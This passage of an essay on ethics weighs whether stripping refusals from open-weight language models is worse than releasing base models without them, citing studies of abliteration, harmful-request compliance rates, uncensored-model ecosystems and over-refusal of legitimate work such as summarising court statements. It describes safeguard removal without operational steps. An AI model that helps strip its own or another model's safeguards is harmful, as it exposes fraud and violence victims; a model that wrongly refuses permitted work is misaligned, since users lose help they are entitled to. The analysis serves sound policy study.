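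*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the more useful comparison, between OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and the models people could already use. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals, so they tested a version without them, which they had also trained to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On biology, this version was the most capable open-weight model overall, but only by a small margin. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

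OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, since it wanted to release the model. But one limitation of the study probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because the researchers gave the rival models no comparable training and so underestimated how dangerous those models could already be made. The result will also date quickly, since it depends on which models were available in August 2025.

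*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open releases with what is already cheap and accessible, and notes that most evaluations don't do this systematically. It also warns that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because further training can make the model more dangerous later. This applies to both models in the matched pair, although people will probably do more of this training on a model from a company with a large following than on a hobbyist's altered copy.

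### Base models

Dombrowski and colleagues tested only models trained to follow instructions. The evidence about base models, which have only been through the first stage of training, is older and more limited. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of unsolved problems, lists providing information on illegal and harmful activities among base models' failures. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, found that base models could carry out malicious instructions and that their output was about as risky as that of models trained for malicious purposes.

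If that is still true, a company can't defend publishing a base model by saying it is awkward to use, though the awkwardness may still make some difference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early account of how to turn a base model into an assistant, acknowledged that models which follow instructions better are also easier to misuse. A developer that teaches its model to follow instructions but not to refuse therefore probably adds more harm than one that uploads the base model, even though neither has removed any refusals.

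It is hard to say how much more harm one publisher adds than the other. Mistral published its instruct model partly to show how easily people could adapt the base model. Once one person has adapted a popular base model and shared the result, nobody else has to, so the fact that the base model is awkward to use may protect people for only a short time.

### What else removal changes

The matched pair assumes that the two models are equally capable and behave alike. Recent evidence suggests that removal can change more than refusals.

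In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested this on a task unrelated to harmful requests. He gave models identical briefings about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and asked whether each share would rise or fall that week. He compared two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with abliterated versions of each, and collected 21,600 decisions covering 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

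The altered models still answered differently from their originals. They predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, though none of the models was good at picking shares. The altered models also used fewer words that express uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in the altered Gemma and rose clearly in the altered Qwen.

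The study tested a single task in Polish on two altered models from the same producer, and Fafuła is an independent researcher whose paper is a draft. He argues that the models became more optimistic rather than just worse, since they still followed instructions about as well as before. The result is evidence that removing refusals has side effects, but it is a weak basis for predicting those effects in another model.

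*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) studied removing refusals for use in courts, which have to process descriptions of crimes that models may refuse to handle. Removal changed the results of three standard tests of ability by at most one point, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 7.1 points. Two people can remove refusals from the same model and produce quite different risks. On a separate test of harmful requests, the original model complied 14.5 per cent of the time, the researchers' altered version 55.5 per cent, and an altered version published by someone else 82.5 per cent.

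Side effects like these can harm people who have no intention of misusing the model. A small business owner who asks an altered model about her savings may get advice that is too optimistic, and the four numbers don't measure this harm because she isn't attacking anyone. This gives a remover a modest extra reason to test the altered model and describe what has changed. A base publisher has a similar duty because its model will have faults too, but there is no original model whose good reputation could mislead people about how it behaves.

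### From answers to victims

None of these researchers measured whether anyone got hurt. A model that complies with a request may give bad advice, and a person with good advice may still lose his nerve, fail to get what he needs or get caught.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 different tools, but the organisation's summary doesn't separate models stripped of their refusals from ordinary chatbots. A link between a chatbot and a death also doesn't show that the attack would have failed without the chatbot.

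10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. An AI system classified 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, and no human checked the results. The share of users who are criminals could be different, because an application may have thousands of users or none.

The share of people who misuse a model and the harm they do are still mostly guesswork, but we don't need either number to compare the matched pair. The two models are equally useful to a fraudster. If the people each release adds are also similar, about the same share of them will misuse the model, and each misuser will do about the same harm on average. Whichever release adds more people then adds more harm.

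### "Someone else would have done it"

Someone who removes a popular model's refusals can fairly say that somebody else would probably have done it. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published uncensored originals, up from roughly 640 before the largely automatic tool appeared. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) holds that people can undo any open model's safeguards with enough further training, so better safeguards can at most make this harder. But there may be nobody else interested in removing an obscure model's refusals.

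Base publishers can less often use the excuse that someone else would have released an equal model, because few organisations have the money and expertise to train a capable one from scratch. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing to alter gpt-oss but couldn't have built a model like it. A company that releases the best open model of its size can't easily point to someone who was about to release an equal one.

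Even when the excuse is true, it may not be a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another example from Frances Howard-Snyder. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed home sick, his friend Hans would have done it instead, in the same way and at the same time. Franz made no difference to what the victim suffered, yet he plainly killed him, and Howard-Snyder thinks Hans's readiness to do it doesn't make Franz's act any less wrong.

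Her assassin, Sassan, differs from Franz because he knows he could shoot Baxter, the second assassin, so he always had control over whether Victor died. Publishers are usually more like Franz, because a remover who decides not to upload a model can't stop others from uploading one.

These cases show that a person can do something terribly wrong without adding any harm. But Franz tortures the man himself and means to kill him, whereas a publisher makes a tool available to strangers, most of whom will never hurt anyone. A closer comparison is a shop that sells crowbars in a town where nine other shops sell them. The shop hardly increases the risk of burglary, and that seems to be a legitimate part of its defence. If a customer says which house he plans to break into, though, the shopkeeper can't excuse the sale by saying that the man could have bought one elsewhere. The availability of substitutes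 seems to excuse adding to a general supply much better than it excuses helping with a particular crime.

Bennett replied to the assassin case by suggesting that we look at when Victor died, since he was going to die whatever happened. If Baxter would have fired a little later, Sassan is responsible for Victor's dying when he did. Critics can change the example so that Baxter would have fired at exactly the same moment, but this hardly ever happens with software. The second remover is usually days or weeks behind the first, and people who lose their savings in those weeks might otherwise have kept them.

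The matched pair is an exception, because both publishers upload on the same day. Suppose that 10,000 people were waiting for a model like these. If either publisher had not uploaded, they would have downloaded the other's model, so neither upload alone added any users. Yet together the two uploads added 10,000. If a publisher is never responsible for supplying what another would have supplied, then nobody is responsible for supplying any of these users.

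In such cases, it seems better to ask how much harm the base model's publisher and the publisher who removed its refusals added together, and to hold each responsible for taking part. Neither could then shift the blame to the other. How much responsibility each bears is a separate question, but removing the refusals is no reason to hold only the remover responsible.

A remover who uses this excuse to discount the harm done by fraudsters who had an alternative must also discount the benefit to users who had one. Hartford defends models without refusals partly because novelists and curious people need them. If 95 per cent of a release's users already had something just as good, the release did very little for those users, including the novelists.

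10a Labs has some evidence that convenience matters more than the number of models available. The number of new applications using uncensored models began to rise quickly in mid-2025, several months before the number of altered models rose sharply. The increase in applications coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run models at home. Hartford's Dolphin models, which Ollama offers, power 30 per cent of the applications. If this pattern holds generally, the person who turns an existing model into a small file that works on any laptop may add more harm than the person who removed its refusals. The same would be true of someone who converted a model that never had refusals.

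### Who supplied the abilities

Tests by Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge. Some defenders of removal may therefore argue that the publisher of a base model contributes more to any harm, because it supplies the model's abilities as well as releasing it without refusals.

This argument is strong when the base model is better than every other model people can download. Its release then helps everyone who wants to misuse it, including skilled groups who could have removed refusals themselves. Removing a model's refusals does little for those groups, because they already had access to the original. So releasing a frontier base model can help more people who intend harm, and more dangerous ones, than removing refusals would.

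The argument is much weaker in the matched pair, because the base publisher supplied abilities that people already had. The remover's original is already public and just as capable as the base publisher's model. Skilled groups can use that original, so neither release helps them much, and both mainly help people whom refusals were stopping.

Sharing the work with the original developer doesn't reduce the harm the remover adds. Suppose that a safe has two locks, and that two people each turn one key. If either had refused, the safe would have stayed shut, so each made the whole difference. In the invented example where the remover is first to strip a new model, nobody would have gained a compliant model if the developer had published nothing or the remover had left the refusals alone, so each of them adds all 120,000 people. The base publisher makes a compliant model available on its own,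 but this doesn't add more harm than when two parties do it together.

The developer's part looks larger once removal becomes almost certain. If someone will remove the refusals from any popular model within days, a company that publishes one can expect most of those 120,000 people to get a compliant version even if a particular remover decides not to act. The company's release then adds nearly all of these users, while the first remover only gives them access a few days earlier. Wallace and colleagues were therefore right to test the altered version of gpt-oss, since OpenAI was in effect about to release that version too.

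The developer's refusals still prevent some harm even if someone will soon remove them, because some people who would misuse a compliant model if they had one will never look for a copy without refusals. A publisher whose base model becomes just as popular gives those people a compliant model. It can therefore add more harm than the developer, and much more than the person who happens to remove the refusals first.

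## What the remover knows and intends

Publishers who add the same amount of harm can differ in what they intend and know. One may hope that people get hurt, another may expect it and regret it, and a third may never have thought about it. If removers usually had worse aims than publishers of base models, or knew more about the danger, removal might be worse for that reason even when the harm is equal.

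### Wanting compliance and wanting harm

Everyone who removes a model's refusals intends the model to comply with requests it used to refuse, but they may not intend the harm that results. For example, a remover may want the model to write a fraudulent email when asked, yet regret it if someone uses that email to steal a person's savings.

In ordinary speech, doing something intentionally can just mean doing it knowingly. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes this wide sense from a narrower one, in which a person's intention is whatever they saw as a reason to act. Someone who uploads a model stripped of its refusals, expecting a few downloaders to commit fraud with it, intentionally helps those downloaders in the wide sense. Whether he intends the frauds in the narrow sense depends on why he uploaded the model. One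 test is to imagine that nobody ever misuses it. A remover who wanted to help novelists would be pleased, but one who wanted a bank's customers defrauded would think the release had failed.

People can abuse this distinction by describing their aims very narrowly. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends could claim that he intends only to absorb the blast and merely foresees his own death. Some harms are so close to the means a person chooses that it seems she must intend them too. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear solution has emerged. The problem is less troublesome here, because the pensioner loses nothing unless somebody decides to send the email, and the same email could instead be used in a novel or in the test data for a bank's spam filter.

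### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as a means to it. The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many people think only the first pilot acts permissibly, even if both raids are equally likely to shorten the war.

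The encyclopedia quotes a traditional version of the doctrine, which Joseph Mangan set out in 1949. Someone may perform an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason for permitting the bad effect.

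According to the encyclopedia, any plausible version also requires people to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argued that this can mean accepting extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. Traditional Catholic versions forbid killing an innocent person as a means, whatever the benefit. A secular version can instead require a stronger justification for harming someone as a means than for harming them as a side effect.

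In *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, Uniacke asks whether the doctrine helps at all when publishing research can have both good and bad effects, and notes that several writers assume it does. Both pilots kill people themselves and are certain that they will, while a publisher creates a risk that somebody else will do wrong. But people also apply the doctrine to risks, so we can still ask what it implies about removers with different aims.

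A security researcher might strip a model's refusals so that it will write attack code, which she uses to test defences. If others use the model for fraud, that contributes nothing to her work, so she neither intends the fraud nor uses it as a means. But she also has a duty to minimise harm. If six colleagues need the model, she can send it to them. Uploading it for everyone adds risk without helping the research, so the research doesn't justify the upload. The same applies to a novelist who wants to write a murder scene, because she can write it with a private copy. To defend publishing the model, she would have to show that it helps other novelists enough to justify the risk.

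A court clerk whose model refuses to summarise witness statements has an even more innocent aim. She wants it to answer requests it should never have refused, and she may regret that the edit also makes it comply with dangerous ones. But she too must look for a narrower remedy, such as further training on the harmless requests it wrongly refused. She can probably choose to some extent how much protection to give up, since two altered versions of the same model in the study of criminal courts complied with harmful requests at very different rates.

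Someone who sells access to a model stripped of its refusals wants his customers' money. A novelist's subscription is worth as much to him as a fraudster's, so he needn't intend any fraud. Quinn's version of double effect helps explain when this changes. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose. A seller who charges everyone the same monthly fee doesn't involve a pensioner whom one of his customers defrauds. If he takes a share of what his customers steal, he does involve her, because his money comes from her savings.

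Even the seller with a flat fee needs a reason serious enough to justify the harm he foresees. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor couldn't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that she didn't intend the death. Profit is a similarly poor reason for helping people commit serious crimes.

A malicious remover fails more simply, because he wants to cause harm. A less obvious case is a campaigner who thinks governments should restrict open-weight models. He uploads a model with its refusals removed, hoping that a wave of frauds will force them to act. His goal may be good, but his plan works only if people lose their savings. In this respect he is like the pilot who kills civilians to end a war.

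How serious a reason each of these people needs depends on more than the size of the harm. Peter Cataldo reports that the Catholic tradition also considers how certain the bad effect is, how close it is to the act, and how much it depends on the act. A fraud that would have happened with another model depends less on this upload, and the fraudster's own decision makes the harm less close to it. Both points reduce the justification that a remover or a base publisher needs.

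### Leaving refusals out on purpose

A base publisher can have any of the aims just described. A company might release an assistant without refusals to let researchers study it, to meet a request from novelists, to spare users from mistaken refusals, to make money from fraudsters, or out of spite. It can act on any of these aims simply by leaving refusals out of the training. If a fraud ring pays it to do this, its aim is far worse than the court clerk's, even though only she removed refusals.

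The one real difference is that a remover always intends the model to comply with something the original refused, whereas the publisher of a base model may have no intention about refusals. A small laboratory might upload a base model because it planned no further training, and nobody there considered whether the model should refuse anything. But a company that trains an assistant to follow instructions and deliberately omits refusals intends compliance as fully as the remover does, so if that intention counts against the remover, it also counts against the company.

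### Judging the act and judging the person

Some philosophers deny that intention makes this kind of difference to what people may do. *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* (Cavanaugh, 2016) quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a patient in great pain who desperately wants a lethal drug. The only available doctor hates him and would inject it out of revenge. Thomson thought the doctor's intention revealed something morally bad about him but did not make the injection impermissible. She objected that the doctrine of double effect would forbid the injection and leave the patient to suffer because the only doctor had the wrong intention. She thought people find the doctrine appealing partly because they confuse whether a person may do something with whether doing it shows her to be a bad person.

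Scanlon agrees with her about the doctor. He imagines a commander asking the prime minister whether a raid is permissible if it will destroy a munitions plant, kill some civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. It would be odd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander intends the deaths. She needs to know whether destroying the plant justifies them. Scanlon thinks bombing civilians to demoralise a country is wrong because demoralising them can't justify killing them, whatever the pilots intend.

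Scanlon explains a pair of hospital cases in the same way. A hospital may give scarce medicine to five patients when a sixth would need all of it to survive. It may not withhold medicine from a patient so that his organs can save five people who need transplants. Defenders of double effect can say that the hospital intends the patient's death only in the transplant case. Scanlon says instead that the duty to treat a patient has an exception when other people need the same medicine, but not when they would benefit from the patient's death. A doctor who breaks this duty reasons badly, but her act is wrong because it breaks the duty, not because of her reasoning.

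On Scanlon's view, the campaigner's upload is wrong if its only justification is that the frauds will shock governments. But if the model is so useful to researchers that anyone may upload it despite the risk, the campaigner may upload it too, even though he hopes for frauds. We can think very badly of him for that hope without thinking the upload was wrong.

The intention still matters as evidence. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010), a review of Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), describes Scanlon as accepting that people's intentions have "predictive significance" because they affect what is likely to happen. A malicious remover may advertise his model to fraudsters and help them use it, so there is more reason to stop him than to stop a novelist with an identical file. This difference disappears in the matched pair, where we assume that the two releases have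 the same effects in order to compare removal itself. Separately, Scanlon allows that what an act expresses can affect whether it is permissible.

Defenders of double effect have replied to both examples. Cavanaugh argues that a doctor's job includes intending to relieve pain, not just relieving it. A doctor who wants revenge and doesn't care about the pain has therefore created her own moral dilemma, and her bad intention still counts against the injection. Foot, who had rejected the distinction between intended and foreseen harm in the 1960s, later wrote that she had been wrong to call it irrelevant. In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* (2003), FitzPatrick argues that Thomson and others misunderstand the role of intention in the doctrine, which he thinks doesn't make permissibility depend on a particular agent's character. *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012) argues that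 the examples against the relevance of intention contain confounding factors.

Lillehammer gives an example in which the person's intention seems to be part of the wrong. Someone tells your friends, truthfully and in front of you, that you were thrown out of a talent competition, and he does it just to humiliate you. It is hard to explain what is wrong with this without mentioning his purpose.

These replies don't apply easily to publishing models. Cavanaugh's reply depends on a professional duty that requires a particular motive, and uploading a file involves no such duty. Uploading also differs from humiliating someone, which may be impossible to do without a certain purpose.

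Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's objection is more relevant. As Wołk (2025) describes it in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, it compares a pilot who bombs civilians to reduce the total number of deaths with one who bombs a factory with no concern for the civilians nearby. The second pilot seems to reason worse, yet a defender of double effect can still hold that only the first acts impermissibly. If so, the defender isn't simply mistaking bad reasoning for a wrong act.

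We can make the same comparison between the campaigner, who regrets the frauds but thinks they will prevent many more, and a remover who likes tinkering and has never thought about pensioners. The tinkerer's attitude is arguably worse, but some people will think the campaigner's upload is harder to justify because he is using other people's losses. They aren't obviously wrong, but they would have to say the same about a campaigner who trained a model without refusals and released it for the same reason, so this can't show that removal is worse.

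### The argument from notice

The moral relevance of what a publisher knows is less disputed than that of what it intends. As Wołk explains Scanlon's view, negligence is impermissible because the agent should have foreseen the harm, even though she didn't intend it. The doctrine of double effect also requires people to weigh the harm they foresee. So if removers have better reason than base publishers to expect harm, both sides can agree that this counts against the removers.

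A critic could argue that they do:

1. A refusal shows that someone judged requests of that kind to be dangerous.
2. The remover knows about the refusals, because he sets out to remove them.
3. Someone who has had a warning has less excuse for overlooking a danger than someone who hasn't.
4. So the remover has less excuse than a base publisher that has had no warning.

Suppose a tenant takes down a sign warning of live wires and then sublets the room. If a lodger gets a shock, the tenant can't truthfully say he had no idea the wires might be dangerous. A landlord who rents out a similar room that never had a sign may be able to.

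Refusals are less reliable than a good warning sign, though. Developers did not intend some of them, and chose others mainly to protect their own reputation. Someone who has seen a model refuse many innocent requests may reasonably doubt that the next refusal indicates a real danger. A refusal to help with explosives is a much clearer warning than a refusal to write a love scene. A licence that forbids removing safety measures may be clearer than either to a remover who has read it.

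Removers also differ in how closely they examine the model's behavior. Someone can run an automatic tool without reading a single refusal. He still knows what the tool is for and could easily have found out what kinds of requests the model refused, so his ignorance is a poor excuse. But he knows less than someone who tests the modified model on a hundred harmful requests and publishes the score.

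The main problem with the argument is that someone who releases a model that never had refusals may know just as much as the remover. Staff at a company that trains models will know that other developers' models refuse certain requests and why, and they may have tested their own model for the same dangers, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. A company that ran such tests and then released its model without refusals would have had a much better warning than a hobbyist gets from watching a model refuse.

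A developer can also be warned after release. Once Röttger had posted examples of what Mistral's instruct model would produce, Mistral could no longer claim ignorance, whatever it had known before.

The argument from notice is strongest when all we know about two publishers is that one removed refusals and the other never added them. We can then be fairly confident that the remover had some warning, and less confident that the base publisher did. Once we learn what each knew and could easily have found out, the removal gives us no further information about their excuses. If both publishers in the matched pair had read the same test results, neither can plead ignorance.

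### How people judge knowing and innocent removal

Three online experiments suggest that knowledge strongly affects how people judge the removal of a barrier. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland recruited 240 Americans for each experiment in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* and used the cart case, with John as the agent and Tom as the victim. Besides the three cases described earlier, they included one in which John puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping.

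Each case had two versions. In the knowing version, John knew that Tom would get hurt and could have avoided it with little sacrifice. In the innocent version, he didn't know and had no way of knowing. In each experiment, 30 people read each of the eight versions, and nobody read more than one.

In the first experiment, people chose whether to call John's conduct "doing harm" or "allowing harm". The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

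| What John does | Version | Chose "doing" over "allowing" | Chose "enabling" when it was an option | Average agreement that he should compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Knowing | 83% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushes the cart | Innocent | 57% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Removes the rock | Knowing | 63% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes the rock | Innocent | 20% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Knowing | 60% | 53% | 6.00 |
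| Blocks Tom's escape | Innocent | 40% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Fails to place a rock | Knowing | 10% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Fails to place a rock | Innocent | 7% | 17% | 2.63 |

People held John almost as responsible for compensating Tom when he knowingly removed the rock as when he knowingly pushed the cart, and the difference was not statistically significant. When he was innocent, they treated removing the rock like failing to place one. Innocence lowered the average rating by 3.37 points for removing the rock and by 1.30 for pushing the cart. So people seem to think that someone who pushes a cart into a person owes something even if he couldn't have known, while someone who removes a barrier owes much less unless he knew what it was holding back.

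Barry and colleagues conclude that people treat enabling as a separate category. The compensation results support this better than the labels people chose. Of the 30 people who read about the knowing removal, about 11 chose "enabling", 10 "doing" and 9 "allowing". More than half chose "enabling" for the innocent push, which philosophers normally treat as a clear case of doing harm.

The experiments don't test double effect, because John never wants Tom to get hurt. The researchers used John's knowledge and the burden of avoiding the injury as stand-ins for culpability. The versions in which he knows also specify that the burden would be small, so we can't separate the effects of the two. No version matches the hobbyist with an automatic tool, who doesn't know about the danger but could easily find out.

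None of the cases involved AI, and the gap between 5.87 for knowingly removing a rock and 4.27 for knowingly failing to place one gives a critic of removal little support, because publishing a base model is also an act. A closer test would compare someone who copies a cart, takes the brakes off the copy and leaves it at the top of a hill for anyone to use with someone who builds a cart without brakes and leaves it there. In both cases, a third person would have to choose to push the cart.

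### When disapproval comes first

The experiments also support the finding of Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) that disapproval makes people more likely to classify an act as doing harm. In the cart experiments, 63 per cent of people said John did harm when he knowingly removed the rock, but only 20 per cent said so when he was innocent, although his movements and the cart's path were the same. Barry and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that whether someone could foresee a harm directly affects how people judge its causes.

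People's judgements about intention may have a similar bias. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many people might say that he intended the workman's death, but that someone who diverts the trolley to save five people merely foresaw it. Yet neither plan requires the workman to die. A critic who says that a remover intended the frauds may likewise only be expressing disapproval of the release. To support the charge, the critic needs evidence that the remover wanted the frauds or needed them for his plan.

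Psychologists have also studied omission bias, which Barry and colleagues describe as a preference for harms caused by omissions over equal or lesser harms caused by acts. This bias may partly explain why removal looks worse, since never adding refusals looks like an omission if we ignore the act of uploading the model. But calling the preference a bias assumes that the difference between acts and omissions doesn't matter morally. Quinn would deny that, so the preference doesn't refute his view.

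Preferring omission to removal is harder to defend when the omission does more harm. Suppose the moderators of a model-sharing site delete a model stripped of its refusals, which would have added £8,000 of fraud. They leave up an equally useful base model that adds £16,000, because nobody tampered with it. Someone who loses her savings to a fraudster using the base model could fairly ask why the moderators gave more weight to tampering than to the amount of fraud.

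## What removing a safeguard expresses

Some people will think worse of a publisher who removes a model's refusals than of one who releases a model that never had them, even if both add the same harm, know the same things and want the same results. They may be objecting to an attitude. Removing refusals that protect people can look like contempt for those people, and it is less obvious that leaving refusals out conveys any attitude.

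### How an act expresses an attitude

Expressive theories of morality hold that an act can be wrong because of the attitude it expresses towards someone. In *Expressive Theories of Law*, Anderson and Pildes give the example of neighbours who casually toss their empty beer bottles onto your lawn. You have to look at the litter and pick it up. You would have the same trouble if a storm had blown the bottles there from their bin, but nobody would have been rude to you. Anderson and Pildes call the rudeness an expressive harm, which a person suffers when others treat her according to a principle that expresses the wrong attitude towards her.

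What an act expresses depends on which reasons a person accepts for doing it. A man might not visit his mother in the hospital because he is contagious, or because he finds hospitals unpleasant. The second reason would be a good one for not watching a television show, but it is a callous reason for not visiting his mother.

An action can express something the person did not intend. Anderson and Pildes describe teenagers who blare a car horn late at night to call a friend. They don't intend to convey anything to the neighbours, but blaring the horn is still inconsiderate because it disregards the neighbours' peace and quiet. An action can even express an attitude that nobody involved has. A musician can play sad music without feeling sad, and legislators who feel no contempt for black citizens could pass a contemptuous law to please white voters.

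Jean Hampton developed a narrower account, of wrongs that demean their victims. Gero (2010), in *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation*, explains it through Hampton's example of the Book of Kells, a medieval manuscript. The book is so valuable that people ought not to burn it, and someone who burns it on purpose denies that value. Hampton thought that wrongdoers deny a person's value in a similar way. On her view, a crime cannot make a person worth less, but it can make them appear to be worth less and encourage other people to believe it. She called the resulting damage moral injury. Dagger (2011), in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*, says she treats a crime as a false claim that the wrongdoer matters more than the victim.

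For Scanlon, the meaning of an act is the significance that a person's willingness to do it has for other people. In *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, a review of Scanlon's book, Gibbard gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only to get good publicity. The tyrant did what morality required, but the man now knows that his safety depends on press coverage. Scanlon thinks that we blame people in response to this kind of meaning.

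### The argument from contempt

A critic of removal could use these ideas as follows:

1. A safeguard embodies concern for the people whom users might hurt with the model.
2. Someone who deliberately removes it rejects that concern.
3. Someone who never adds one need not be rejecting anything.
4. Rejecting concern for people wrongs them, whatever happens afterwards.
5. So the remover wrongs possible victims in a way that the base publisher need not.

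This argument appeals to critics because it doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt. Releasing the fortieth copy of a model with its refusals removed adds almost no fraud, but it could express as much contempt as releasing the first.

### What a refusal embodies

Some refusals have nothing to do with concern for victims. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. eWeek reported that when researchers asked R1 how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, an American chipmaker, it avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. That answer seems to protect no one, except perhaps the Chinese government. Someone who retrains the model to answer the question properly isn't rejecting concern for victims, because the evasion was never based on such concern.

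A harder case is a company that trains its model to refuse questions about bombs purely to stay out of the news. The refusal can still express concern for the people a bomb would hurt, because protecting them is its obvious point, just as music can express sadness when the musician isn't sad. Similarly, if a restaurant keeps a fire extinguisher only because its insurer insists, a waiter who throws it out can't defend himself by saying that the owner never cared about the diners.

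The first premise is plausible for refusals to help with bombs and fraud, but not for political evasions or accidental refusals, such as the refusal to answer the spy puzzle. Someone who removes them all does reject some concern for victims, but much of what they remove has nothing to do with that concern.

### Rejecting the developer's authority

Removers often say they object to the people who chose the refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote a program that removes refusals automatically and called it Heretic. He complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities", the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Hartford similarly denies that there is any "one true correct alignment".

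These complaints are about who makes the rules. Someone can object to that and still think a pensioner's savings matter, and Weidmann's fear about power is about what could happen to ordinary people. This is a serious problem for the second premise, since a person can reject a developer's authority without rejecting the victims' claims.

But it isn't a complete defence. Suppose a chef tears up head office's hygiene rules because he resents head office. If his kitchen stays spotless, he has expressed nothing towards the diners. If he also stops washing his hands, they have a complaint, and having thought only about head office doesn't help him, any more than having thought only about their friend helps the teenagers.

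Someone who removes a model's refusals may reject the developer's authority but still care about victims. He can show that he cares by making a narrower edit, adding his own filter, or giving the model only to people he has reason to trust. If he uploads the model for everyone with its refusals removed and takes no other precautions, his action may express disregard for victims even though he cares about them.

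Hartford assumes that his readers want uncensored models for "science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz" (roughly, laughs). The list is plainly a joke, but on Anderson and Pildes's account we can still ask whether someone with the right attitude towards the pensioner would accept each item as a reason for exposing her to a little more fraud. Such a person might accept science, and perhaps freedom, if the benefit were large enough, but wouldn't accept laughs. A publisher who released a base model for laughs would fail in the same way.

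### What leaving refusals out can express

A small laboratory that uploads a base model without thinking about refusals isn't rejecting anything. The teenagers weren't either, but they were still inconsiderate. What the laboratory expresses depends on whether it should have thought about the people its users might hurt, and by 2026 anyone who trains language models has been reminded many times to think about them.

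The third premise is even weaker when a developer knows its model will help with harmful requests. Suppose a company asks its finished assistant a hundred questions about committing fraud and gets useful answers to 97. It estimates that adding refusals would take two weeks, but it releases the model without them that afternoon. The company has treated avoiding a two-week delay as more important than protecting the people its users will defraud. That seems at least as callous as anything a hobbyist expresses by running Heretic.

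Perhaps none of the company's staff feel that way, but Anderson and Pildes argue that a group can express an attitude that none of its members has. In their example, everyone in a residents' association dislikes one neighbour, but they have agreed to keep personal dislikes out of group decisions, so the association treats him as a friend. Conversely, employees who would each hate to see a pensioner robbed can jointly follow a release policy that gives no weight to her interests.

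The critic's best reply is that taking something away often does express more than never providing it. A town without a memorial to its drowned fishermen may not have got round to building one, but if the council demolishes an existing memorial, the families will want to know why. Anderson and Pildes's explanation of such cases is that social relationships depend partly on people openly acknowledging one another, and someone who withdraws that acknowledgment can repudiate the relationship.

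The remover hasn't withdrawn any acknowledgment of his own, since the developer trained the refusals and the original model still has them. But someone who printed postcards of a fishermen's memorial with the names scratched out could badly insult the families, even though the memorial itself was untouched. So pointing out that the original model still refuses is a good answer to the complaint that the remover took a barrier away, but a weaker answer to the complaint that he showed contempt.

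Whether the postcards are an insult depends on why he made them. A designer who deletes the names to make a template for another town's memorial insults nobody. A council that votes against building a memorial because the fishermen were foreigners insults the families as much as one that knocks a memorial down. Removing a safeguard is good evidence that somebody made a decision, just as it was good evidence that the remover had notice of the danger. Once we know both publishers made a decision, we have to look at their reasons.

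### Names and model cards

A release usually comes with a name and a model card, the description on its download page. If the meaning of an act is public, the name and model card are some of the best evidence of what the release means.

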